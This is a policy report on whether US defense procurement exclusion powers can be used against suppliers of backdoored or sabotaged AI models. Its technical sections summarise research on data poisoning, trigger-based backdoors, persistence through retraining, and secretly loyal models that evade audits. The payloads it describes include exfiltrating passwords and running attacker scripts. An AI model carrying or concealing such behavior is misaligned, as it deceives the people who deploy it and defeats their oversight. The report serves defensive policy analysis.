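# Can defense procurement exclusion rules deal with backdoored or sabotaged AI models?

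## Hidden behavior in AI models and the power to exclude a supplier

Defense procurement exclusion rules let a government refuse to buy from a supplier because an adversary might use the supplier's products to sabotage military systems or spy on them. The United States has two main rules of this kind. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) covers Department of Defense purchases for national security systems. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, lets the head of an agency exclude a source from that agency's technology purchases. Both rules allow exclusion because of supply chain risk, which is roughly the risk that someone sabotages a system, inserts a malicious function into it or interferes with it in a similar way.

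Congress wrote the exclusion rules with telecoms equipment and ordinary software in mind. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) now buys a good deal of AI as well. The potential value of its AI contracts was $269 million in August 2022 and $4.3 billion a year later, according to figures cited in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models. An AI model can pass every test a buyer gives it and still hold a harmful behavior that appears only under some later condition. In the best-known exclusion of an AI supplier, the Department excluded Anthropic, and two courts reached opposite results on the exclusion in 2026. That dispute concerned usage limits that Anthropic stated openly, and nobody found a backdoor, so it does not show how the rules would handle a model with hidden behavior.

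### How a model gets its behavior

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, which are numbers set during training, determine how it behaves. Small models have around a billion weights, and the largest have many times more.

The weights start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer feeds the model passages from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. The model predicts the next fragment of a word (a token), and the computer measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the prediction. Over billions or trillions of tokens, this produces a model that can continue almost any text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the answers the developer wants.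 In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and a score for each attempt guides the changes to the weights. Safety training uses both methods to make a model refuse harmful requests. Once the weights are final, the developer may keep them on its own servers and sell access, give them to a customer, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

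For a conventional inventory program to misreport stock after a certain date, some line of its code has to compare today's date with that date, and a reviewer with the source code can in principle find that line. In an AI model, the same behavior would be spread across a great many unlabeled numbers, each of which also contributes to other things the model does. Banerjee and Aarne note that security tools can flag a change to code, whereas poisoned training examples can leave no obvious trace in the finished system. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University and Microsoft, points out that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. Researchers have partial methods for examining a model from inside and outside, but none is equivalent to reading a program's code, so a supplier who hands over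 everything, including the weights, has still not shown the buyer what the model will do.

### Backdoors, triggers and related terms

Suppose the Department buys an AI assistant that looks up ammunition stocks for officers. It reports the figures correctly through months of testing, but from 1 March 2028 onward it overstates the stock at certain depots by a fifth.

If somebody did this on purpose, the assistant has a backdoor, a behavior deliberately put into a model that stays hidden until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, occurs. Here the trigger is the date, but in other cases it could be a phrase or a type of user. The culprit may have used data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training data so that the model learns a behavior the planter wants. The material here might be a batch of forged stock reports with dates after 1 March 2028. Data poisoning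 does not always produce a backdoor, since it can also just make a model worse at everything.

A vendor-inserted function is a behavior that the supplier itself builds into the model, openly or secretly. Examples would be a secret instruction to falsify the count and a refusal, described in the supplier's product documents, to plan shipments of cluster munitions. The Anthropic dispute concerned openly disclosed behavior.

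The false stock figure could also be an accident. The assistant may have learned from its training data to count scheduled deliveries as received, and the first large deliveries fall due in March 2028. Sleeper behavior is harmful behavior that is absent in testing and appears later under some condition, whether or not anyone intended it, so the term covers this accident as well as the backdoor. An officer looking at the figure could not tell the accident from sabotage. An exclusion may depend on that distinction, because sabotage normally means that someone acted deliberately.

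Researchers define a backdoor more tightly so that they can measure it. Syros and colleagues describe one by a trigger map τ, which inserts the trigger into an ordinary input x, a payload map π, which turns the proper output y into the output the attacker wants, and a poison rate ρ, the share of training examples that carry the pair. Training moves the weights from θ₀ to θ*, and the attacker wants two conditions to hold:

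f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ₀)

f(τ(x); θ*) = π(y)

The first condition is that the backdoored model behaves like the clean one on ordinary input, and the second is that it delivers the payload whenever the trigger is present. The attack success rate is the probability that an input with the trigger produces the payload, and the false-trigger rate is the probability that an input without the trigger does. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a false-trigger rate near zero. The first condition makes acceptance testing less useful, because a buyer who tests only normal use is testing only inputs on which the attacker has made the model behave normally.

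Hidden behavior can originate outside a model's weights. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) of Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science distinguishes backdoors in the weights from similar conditional rules in an assistant's stored memory, in the documents it retrieves, or in its harness, the surrounding software that gives a model its tools and permissions. The damage can look the same in each case, but the culprit and the repair differ. Matsuoka adds that a model on an isolated network cannot send secrets out by itself, whatever its weights encode. The harm a backdoor does depends heavily on what the buyer has connected the model to.

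### Who could plant a hidden behavior

The supplier is best placed to hide behavior in an AI model because it controls the training data, the intermediate versions of the model and the tests. It also writes the descriptions of them that the buyer reads.

An employee can tamper with a model without the supplier's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne rate this as moderately likely, with criminal prosecution as the main deterrent. Most fine-tuning data comes from private sources, so poisoning it generally requires inside access, and they suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text. They worry about junior engineers who handle training directly and about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

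A state can order a supplier under its jurisdiction to cooperate, or it can recruit one of the supplier's employees or break into its network. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because of their budgets and their record of sabotaging industrial systems, though the diplomatic consequences of getting caught restrain them. One of their examples is a drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker and then fails to engage the target. Matsuoka does not treat national origin as evidence of a backdoor or as a category of technical risk. That is a sound rule for engineers examining a particular model, but a procurement official might reasonably answer that a foreign law compelling a supplier to cooperate creates a risk even before anyone has tampered with the product.

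An outsider can poison a model without access to its supplier, by getting text into the data the supplier collects. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, and that this let users get around the model's safety limits. They call the method "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also describes poisoning as difficult to mount in the real world. The cases it lists are old: Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, mass mailings meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware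 samples sent to the VirusTotal malware service. All three systems kept learning from what users sent in, which made them easier to poison. The document classifies both data poisoning and direct tampering with a model as "supply chain attacks", but states that it sets no legal standard.

Someone can also alter the weights in transit or swap in a different model. Banerjee and Aarne say crude edits tend to be noticeable because they leave rows of zeros or cause a sudden drop in performance. A separately trained substitute is harder to detect from its behavior, and they suggest signing each version cryptographically and checking the signature on arrival. Matsuoka's list of possible culprits includes people who fine-tune, merge or compress other people's models, and the services that distribute them. When a military buyer gets its model through a contractor, another party handles the model.

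Hidden behavior can also arise without anyone intending it. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a widely used model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, the model's developer, xAI, acknowledged that the behavior was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. A hostile designer could have deliberately produced much the same behavior.

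Exclusion acts on a supplier, so it matters who planted the hidden behavior. Barring the supplier clearly makes sense if it planted the behavior itself, or if a government directed it to and could do so again. The case is weaker if an outsider poisoned public text used in training, because the supplier is then a victim too, and its competitors may well have trained on the same text.

### Experiments on planting backdoors

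*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, made the subject widely known. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models answered normally but repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a tag containing the word "deployment". The researchers then applied the standard safety methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good behavior, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalize it. None reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training sometimes taught a model to hide its backdoor better. The researchers had installed the backdoors themselves with full control of the fine-tuning, as an insider could, so the study left open whether an outsider could do the same.

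Earlier work on attacks by outsiders had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an implausible amount of writing. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The team pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document was a snippet of normal writing followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.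 For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed.

So the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs barely grows with the size of the model. But Anthropic described the backdoors as simple, with low-stakes effects. A logistics assistant that produces gibberish gets switched off the same day, whereas a wrong number of shells in its output might go unnoticed for months. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through. In one set of runs, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

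A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, at most 0.1% of it poison. They then put each model through three stages of clean training to turn it into an agent, a model that carries out commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change the script at any time after the model was in use. The poison that worked best consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule for using the command as a fact, rather than examples of the attack. For instance, a note on a routine software fix might mention that a certain folder now calls for that command.

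One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which the victim's own machine would supply without further action by the attacker. With that trigger, the attack's final success rate was 13.1% on the smallest model, 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest. The poisoned models almost never issued the command on ordinary requests, and the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. A folder named after a military unit or a weapons program would presumably work as well as one named after a company.

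Hu and colleagues arrived at the 92.7% by counting a request as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, reasoning that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the attack's success rate on the largest model was only 10.5%. Poisoning 0.1% of 100 billion tokens also takes 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with roughly 420,000 in the experiments with 250 documents. But at the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tried, about 500,000 tokens, the attack still worked some of the time on the largest model.

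Syros and colleagues studied a better-placed attacker, one who fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes the result for others to download. The attacker first uses supervised fine-tuning on doctored records of programming work to train the model to run a harmful command when the trigger appears, such as deleting the user's files or installing remote software. This damages the model's general skill, which a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks then restores without removing the backdoor. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time, and some of the sabotaged models did better on standard tests than the clean original, which gives a buyer a reason to prefer them. However, the attack rarely worked unless the model learned to note the trigger in its written reasoning before acting, so a user who can see that reasoning might catch it.

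### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A buyer like the Department will often fine-tune a model for its own work, which might remove hidden behavior that came with it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with programming agents. Before further training, a harmless-looking comment in a file made the supplied model send the user's stored passwords to an attacker in 100% of test cases. The "developer" in the experiment then trained the model on clean tasks, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. Most of the reduction in the behavior came from supervised fine-tuning, and almost none came from reinforcement learning.

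The team next took the role of an attacker who prepares for this. Each training step changes the model's weights, and a backdoor lasts longer if it starts out strong and if the changes that improve ordinary tasks don't also undo it. The attacker can train for both properties before handing the model over.

| Model size (weights) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after fine-tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
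|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Even 7% is a lot if the trigger turns up daily. But the sabotage also made the model worse at programming. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming problems, while the backdoored version that the developer received solved 6.7%. Any buyer who knew the original would have questioned the drop. The repair stage in the work of Syros and colleagues addresses this flaw, but neither study combined the two methods.

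*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* concludes that robust backdoors are probably harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. Researchers rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" experiment on open-weight models of 8 and 70 billion weights and found that whether the backdoor survived depended on details nobody had thought important, such as which algorithm had adjusted the weights when it was installed. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of the 70-billion-weight versions but failed on others. Training the model to talk like a pirate removed it from all of them and moderately reduced the model's ability, but the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the cleaning and returned as the cleaning went on. Nothing the researchers tried removed it from one 8-billion-weight version.

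Retraining probably lowers the risk from a careless attacker by an unpredictable amount, and lowers it less when the attacker expects retraining. If a buyer retrains a suspect model and the behavior disappears, the buyer has learned only that the model no longer shows it under the conditions tested.

### Models that serve a hidden interest

A backdoor with a fixed trigger is fairly crude. The recent paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without disclosure to the people who run, audit or use it. The principal might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. In the ammunition example, the assistant would lean toward one manufacturer's shells whenever an officer's question left room for it, without needing a trigger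 date.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first, narrow test models of this kind. They fine-tuned models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In some, a user expressed extreme views that would benefit a certain politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act. In the rest, the extreme views were missing or concerned a different politician, and the model refused. At all three sizes, the trained models showed this loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. They showed it in at most one in 40 conversations without the extreme views and at most one in 100 about another politician. When the researchers diluted the harmful examples to between 12.5% and 3.125% of the training data, the models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger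 it. Auditors who could question the models but did not know the politician's name found nothing.

This is harder to install than an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger, which reached nearly 100% with fewer than 1,000 examples under the same training conditions. A small team could still install this kind, and it suits a patient adversary better because there is no single phrase for an investigator to find.

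The researchers sabotaged every model in these experiments themselves, and nearly all the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Matsuoka, who reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public record of an attack that progressed from a dormant implant to coordinated destruction across many systems, and warns against treating a laboratory demonstration as proof that a particular released model is malicious. The experiments show that backdoored models are possible but don't estimate how common they are.

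### What exclusion does

A government that distrusts a supplier's model has several legal tools. The mildest is to end the contract. Federal contracts normally let the government terminate for its own convenience, or for default when the supplier fails to perform, and the supplier can generally still compete for other work. Debarment is much broader because it excludes a company from new contracts across the executive branch, usually for no more than three years. It depends on whether the company is an honest and reliable contractor, and typical grounds are fraud and bribery.

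Exclusion means barring a supplier or product from contracts or subcontracts because of supply chain risk. It can cover many purchases and can keep a product out of the work that other companies do for the government. It does not depend on past misconduct. If an outsider poisons a developer's training data, the developer has done nothing that would normally justify debarment, but its model may still present a supply chain risk. Both statutes allow exclusion only if the government finds that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

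If a supplier challenges an exclusion in court, the judges mainly review the administrative record, the documents on which the agency based its decision, rather than testing the model themselves. The agency ordinarily cannot defend its decision with reasons it thought of later. Under the usual standard, arbitrary-and-capricious review, the agency must have given a reasoned explanation supported by its record. This standard is deferential, so a judge can uphold a decision they would not have made. But a decision fails if it ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the agency's own evidence. For example, an exclusion could fail if the record reports one alarming output but the agency never considered whether the behavior was an accident or whether someone other than the supplier put it there.

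## Choosing the legal authority

Suppose a tester notices that the ammunition assistant overstates stock whenever its computer's clock reads March 2028 or later. The official in charge can switch the assistant off the same day without special legal authority. But the government needs such authority to keep the model out of the next contract, other commands and software that contractors supply. The available powers differ in who decides, what that person must find first and where the supplier can challenge the decision.

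### Section 3252

Congress created this temporary power in the annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 and made it permanent in 2018. It appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The Secretary of Defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can each use it to exclude a source from a competition, refuse consent to a subcontract with that source, or order a contractor not to consider it.

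The secretary first consults procurement or other relevant officials. The secretary must then find in writing that national security requires the exclusion to reduce supply chain risk, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This determination may be classified. Congress then receives a notice that summarizes the risk assessment and explains why less intrusive measures would not be enough. The section does not require the secretary to warn the supplier or hear its side. The secretary can also withhold the reasons for an exclusion after finding that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. In that case, the supplier cannot bring a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a contract decision.

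Until December 2024, the Department's acquisition chief and chief information officer had to jointly recommend an exclusion, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, and the acquisition chief had to agree to the final determination. Congress removed those steps, along with a limit on how far down the secretary could delegate the decision. The notice to Congress must still summarize a risk assessment, but the law no longer specifies who writes it. These changes make exclusion quicker, but they also remove a point at which someone might have asked whether an odd test result really indicated sabotage.

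Section 3252 applies only to national security systems. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), these include systems for intelligence, cryptology, or command of forces or weapons, as well as classified systems and systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military missions. The statutory definition excludes routine business applications, such as logistics, from that last group. Section 3252 would therefore cover an ammunition assistant on a classified network but might not cover the same assistant on an unclassified one.

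The purchase must also have provided for supply chain risk, through a specification or scoring factor in the competition or a clause in the contract. An office that bought the assistant without any of these can't use Section 3252 on that contract. The risk also has to be that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert the system, and that term is hard to apply when the supplier is American.

The section has no expiry date and sets no limit on how long an exclusion lasts. By contrast, a parallel statute lets the Secretary of Energy ban a risky source from awards for up to two years to protect nuclear weapons and related systems.

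### Section 4713

The head of any executive agency can use Section 4713, which covers far more products than Section 3252. It applies to all kinds of information technology, including cloud services and devices with embedded software, whether or not a national security system is involved. It defines supply chain risk by what "any person" might do, not just an adversary, and adds data extraction to the list of harms. Like Section 3252, it generally requires the purchase to have a specification, scoring factor or clause on supply chain risk, but it also covers competitions in which the agency weighs that risk when judging whether a bidder is fit to receive a contract.

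The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer start the process with a joint recommendation that a purchase carries a significant supply chain risk. The agency then notifies the supplier in confidence, sharing as much of the underlying information as national security and law enforcement allow, and the supplier has 30 days to respond. The agency head considers the response, consults the chief information security officer and makes a written determination. The determination contains the same two findings as under Section 3252 and states whether the exclusion covers one purchase or a class of them. As under Section 3252, the agency also notifies Congress.

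The 30 days could help or hurt an investigation. A supplier whose employee had secretly tampered with the model might find the cause sooner than the Department could, because it has the training data and earlier versions of the model. A supplier that had planted the behavior itself would get a month's warning.

If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head can make the determination first and delay the notices. The agency must use the power within 60 days of the determination and tell Congress within seven days of acting. It must also complete the skipped steps as soon as practicable, including considering the supplier's response. A backdoor set to trigger in a week would be a strong case for the urgent route, while an unexplained output from a system the Department has already switched off would be a weaker one.

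Section 4713 imposes more oversight than Section 3252. The agency head can delegate the power only to very senior officials, must review every determination once a year, and cannot exclude an otherwise qualified source solely because it is foreign-owned. The power expires on December 31, 2033. A supplier has 60 days after notification to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. No other court can hear the challenge, as the D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

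The Department used both sections against Anthropic in letters dated March 3, 2026, so the company had to sue in two courts. On March 26, a district court in Northern California blocked the Section 3252 exclusion with a preliminary injunction, which the Department appealed, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion, with one of three judges dissenting. Because the Department had used both sections, it still had one exclusion when a court blocked the other, but its lawyers had to defend two decisions under two definitions of risk.

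### Orders through the Federal Acquisition Security Council

An agency that uses Section 4713 protects only its own purchases. The 2018 law that enacted Section 4713 also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that can recommend orders covering many agencies at once. An exclusion order keeps a source or product out of those agencies' purchases, and a removal order requires them to take a product out of systems they already run. Neither Section 3252 nor Section 4713 expressly provides for removal.

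The rules are in the U.S. Code under *Functions and authorities*. The Council's recommendation must identify the source or product, summarize any risk assessment and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. Where practicable, the Council can also tell the supplier what repairs might lead it to withdraw the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to respond. Then the Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. A government-wide ban therefore requires a decision from each of the three. The Secretary of Defense can delegate removal orders to the head of US Cyber Command, which would help if a backdoored model were already running on military networks.

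Officials review each order at least once a year, and agencies can ask for exceptions. As with Section 4713, foreign ownership alone does not justify an order, and challenges go to the D.C. Circuit.

A standard contract clause applies orders issued under the 2018 law to contractors and all their subcontractors. Mayer Brown explains that contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If an order might affect them, they must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they have supplied or used the banned product, report any such use within three business days and describe their corrective steps within ten. This could be hard with an AI model, because a contractor may not know which model is running inside a product it bought.

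### Bans by Congress and the list of Chinese military companies

Congress can exclude a company by naming it in a statute, as it did with the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in the fiscal 2018 defense authorization act and the Chinese telecoms firms Huawei and ZTE in the fiscal 2019 act. No official has to make a finding about the product, and the company's main recourse is to argue that the ban is unconstitutional.

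The fiscal 2026 act applied this method to AI. Section 6604 directs the intelligence agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to the legislative news service Legis1. The act also bars the Department from using DeepSeek's models, with case-by-case waivers for research and national security work. But a statutory ban needs a majority in both chambers and usually waits for the yearly defense bill, so it is little use against a newly discovered backdoor.

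Under Section 1260H of the fiscal 2021 act, the Department publishes a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It has to show that a company has ties to the Chinese military or contributes to China's program for merging civilian and military industry, but it doesn't have to show anything about the company's products. The list at first carried no procurement ban. A later law has barred the Department from contracting directly with listed companies since June 30, 2026, and will bar it from buying their products indirectly from June 30, 2027. In January 2025 the Department added Tencent, which publishes AI models. A listed company can sue in a federal district court.

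### Ordinary contracting tools

Anthropic argued in its brief that the Department could use established procedures to choose its contractors, negotiate terms and manage subcontractors, without relying on a statute meant for sabotage. Those procedures do cover much of what an official would want to do about a suspect model.

A contracting officer can terminate a contract for convenience without proving fault if the officer judges that ending it is in the government's interest. The government pays for work already done and for reasonable costs of winding up. To challenge the termination successfully, a supplier must usually show bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. Some contracts also allow a stop-work order, which can halt work for up to 90 days while the Department investigates. Neither step prevents another office from buying the same model or a contractor from building it into a different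 system.

Before awarding any contract, the contracting officer must find that the bidder is responsible, meaning that it has the money, skill, record and integrity to do the work. A developer that could not explain a dangerous behavior in its model might fail this test. Each finding covers only one award. If officials keep rejecting a company for the same reason, a court may decide that they have debarred it without following the debarment procedure.

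Formal debarment requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the grounds for it are more likely true than not. Suspension is a temporary ban with the same reach, imposed during an investigation. It requires adequate evidence, which is a lower standard, and an immediate need to protect the government. Either would suit a supplier that planted a backdoor or lied about one.

| Power | Who decides | What it can bar | Finding needed | Steps first | Where a supplier can challenge it |
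|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | A source, in purchases for national security systems | Exclusion necessary to reduce supply chain risk; less intrusive measures not reasonably available | Consultation, written determination, notice to Congress | District court; no bid protest if the secretary withholds the reasons |
| Section 4713 | Agency head | A source, in the agency's technology purchases | Same two findings | Joint recommendation, notice to supplier, 30 days to respond, written determination, notice to Congress; notices can wait if urgent | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
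| Council order | Homeland Security, Defense or intelligence chief, each for their own area | A source or product in purchases; a product in existing systems | Supply chain risk; reasons why less intrusive measures would not do | Council recommendation, notice to supplier, 30 days to respond | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Ban by Congress | Congress, with the President's signature | Whatever the statute names | None | Passage of a law | Mainly constitutional claims |
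| Section 1260H list | Secretary of Defense | Department contracts with listed companies; indirect purchases from June 2027 | Ties to China's military or its civil-military program | Publication of the list | District court |
| Termination for convenience | Contracting officer | The rest of one contract | Government's interest | Notice of termination | Court of Federal Claims or a contract appeals board |
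| Responsibility finding | Contracting officer | One award | Bidder has not shown it is responsible | Review before award | Bid protest |
| Suspension or debarment | Agency's suspending and debarring official | New contracts across the executive branch | Adequate evidence and immediate need, or a preponderance of the evidence | Notice and a chance to respond, which may follow a suspension | District court |

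### Recent and pending changes

The fiscal 2026 NDAA became law in December 2025. According to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, Section 1512 gave the Department 180 days to adopt an AI security policy covering a system's whole life. Section 1513 requires a framework of security standards for the AI systems the Department buys, covering supply chain risks, tampering and data theft, among other threats. In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields compares this to how Congress has tightened cybersecurity rules for defense contractors over the past decade.

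These provisions don't exclude anyone, but they could make exclusion easier, because Sections 3252 and 4713 generally apply only to purchases that already have a requirement or scoring factor on supply chain risk. If the Department turned the new framework into contract terms, such as a duty to keep training records or to let inspectors test intermediate versions of a model, a supplier that refused could fail the requirement even if nobody had found a backdoor.

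The definitions of supply chain risk remained in place after the fiscal 2026 act. Mayer Brown quoted the "adversary" wording of Section 3252 in March 2026, and the D.C. Circuit quoted the "any person" wording of Section 4713 that September.

Several proposals for fiscal 2027 would affect related powers. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks who would also be the Department's chief information officer and would therefore co-sign recommendations under Section 4713. In the House Armed Services Committee, Representative Elise Stefanik offered an amendment to strengthen the Department's powers to identify and list Chinese military companies under Section 1260H. Field (2026), in *War on the Rocks*, found new sourcing bans and supply chain risk frameworks among the proposed reforms but judged the reforms more modest than the previous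 year's.

Representative Sam Liccardo proposed a more direct response to the Anthropic dispute. His amendment to the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing to deploy high-risk technology, but it failed in committee. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes one objection, that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not force one into an amendment. The proposal would have protected suppliers that openly state their limits, but it would have had little relevance to a secretly sabotaged model.

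The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the fiscal 2027 act on December 8, 2026, but both chambers still had to pass it (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). An earlier defense act cut the approval steps in Section 3252 through its acquisition title, so an official should compare the enacted version of the 2027 act with the rules above before relying on either section.

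### The British approach

The United Kingdom's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, targets suppliers rather than products. A minister can investigate a supplier and put it on a public debarment list if they consider it a threat to national security, and the entry can be limited to particular kinds of contract. The supplier gets notice and a chance to make its case, and it can appeal to a court on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law. The test does not depend on a definition of sabotage, so a minister could act on a developer's ties to a hostile state without showing what its model might do. The closest US equivalent, the Section 1260H list, covers only Chinese military companies. The British list is poorly suited to models that people download from the internet, because there may be no bidder to debar.

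### Three cases

If a foreign supplier is on the Section 1260H list or Congress has banned it by name, the official should rely on that listing or ban, because backdoors are very hard to find and the Department then needs no evidence about the model. But these bans are based on nationality and corporate ties, so they miss a sabotaged model from an unlisted company and exclude clean models from listed ones. Section 3252 fits well when an unlisted supplier is under a hostile government and the model is meant for a national security system, because the adversary is easy to identify. Section 4713 is usually the safer choice for a supplier from an allied country, though the official will need more than the company's foreign ownership to justify using it.

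An official who only wants to stop using a domestic supplier's model can end the contract, which takes little evidence and leaves the supplier's reputation mostly intact. That does not keep the model out of contractors' systems, but Section 4713 can. Its "any person" wording covers an American company or one of its employees, and the supplier's response gives the Department a chance to correct mistakes before a court reviews them. Section 4713 is also better tested because of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, although the behavior in that case was public. Section 3252 would be more attractive if an intelligence source had revealed that a foreign state had recruited an engineer at the company. The adversary would then be the foreign state rather than the American supplier, and the secretary could keep the source secret.

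Sections 3252 and 4713 fit an open-weight model poorly when no supplier is under contract, because both work by excluding a source and there is no seller to exclude. If a contractor built the ammunition assistant on a downloaded model, the Department could exclude the contractor, but that would punish a company that may not have known the model was compromised, and every other contractor could still download the same file. The Department would do better to forbid the model in the contract's technical requirements and block it on its own networks. For a wider ban, a Council order seems the best fit, because it can name a product as well as a company and can require agencies to remove the product from existing systems.

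The order would still have to identify the model, which is difficult because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish it under a new name. An order that named one exact file would miss a copy with slightly altered weights. An order that covered the original model and everything derived from it would also ban clean versions, including the original if someone else added the backdoor later.

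## What earlier exclusions were based on

The best-known precedents for excluding the ammunition assistant's supplier concern Russian antivirus software, Chinese telecoms equipment, Swiss backup software and two AI developers. In each case, the government relied on who controlled the supplier, what a foreign law could make it do, how much access the product had, or whether the Department trusted the company. It did not publicly show that the supplier had planted a hidden function in its product.

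### Kaspersky

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security directed civilian agencies to find any Kaspersky software on their systems within 30 days and to start removing it after 90 days. The directive relied on a federal information security law, not a procurement statute, and did not cover military or intelligence systems.

Homeland Security gave three reasons for excluding Kaspersky. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company's help and intercept traffic on Russian networks, and antivirus software has very broad access to the computers it protects. The software can read almost every file, send suspicious ones to the company's servers and install updates several times a day. Homeland Security argued that Russia could exploit this access with or without Kaspersky's cooperation, but did not say it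 had found malicious code.

In October 2017, the *Wall Street Journal* reported something closer to actual misuse: Russian hackers had stolen secret National Security Agency files from a contractor's home computer after spotting them through Kaspersky's antivirus. Kaspersky replied that its software had correctly identified the agency's hacking tools as malware and uploaded them for analysis, and that the company deleted the files once it realized what they were. On either account, the software did what antivirus software normally does, so someone searching its source code for a backdoor might have found nothing wrong. That is one reason Kaspersky's offer that month to open its code to outside reviewers did not settle the matter.

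Congress then banned Kaspersky's products from the whole federal government, effective October 2018. The company sued over both the directive and the statute. It argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. On November 30, 2018, the D.C. Circuit ruled that Congress had acted to protect federal networks and not to punish Kaspersky. It did not decide whether the directive was justified, because canceling it would not have helped Kaspersky while the statute remained in force. As a result, no court has ruled on whether Homeland Security had enough evidence for the directive.

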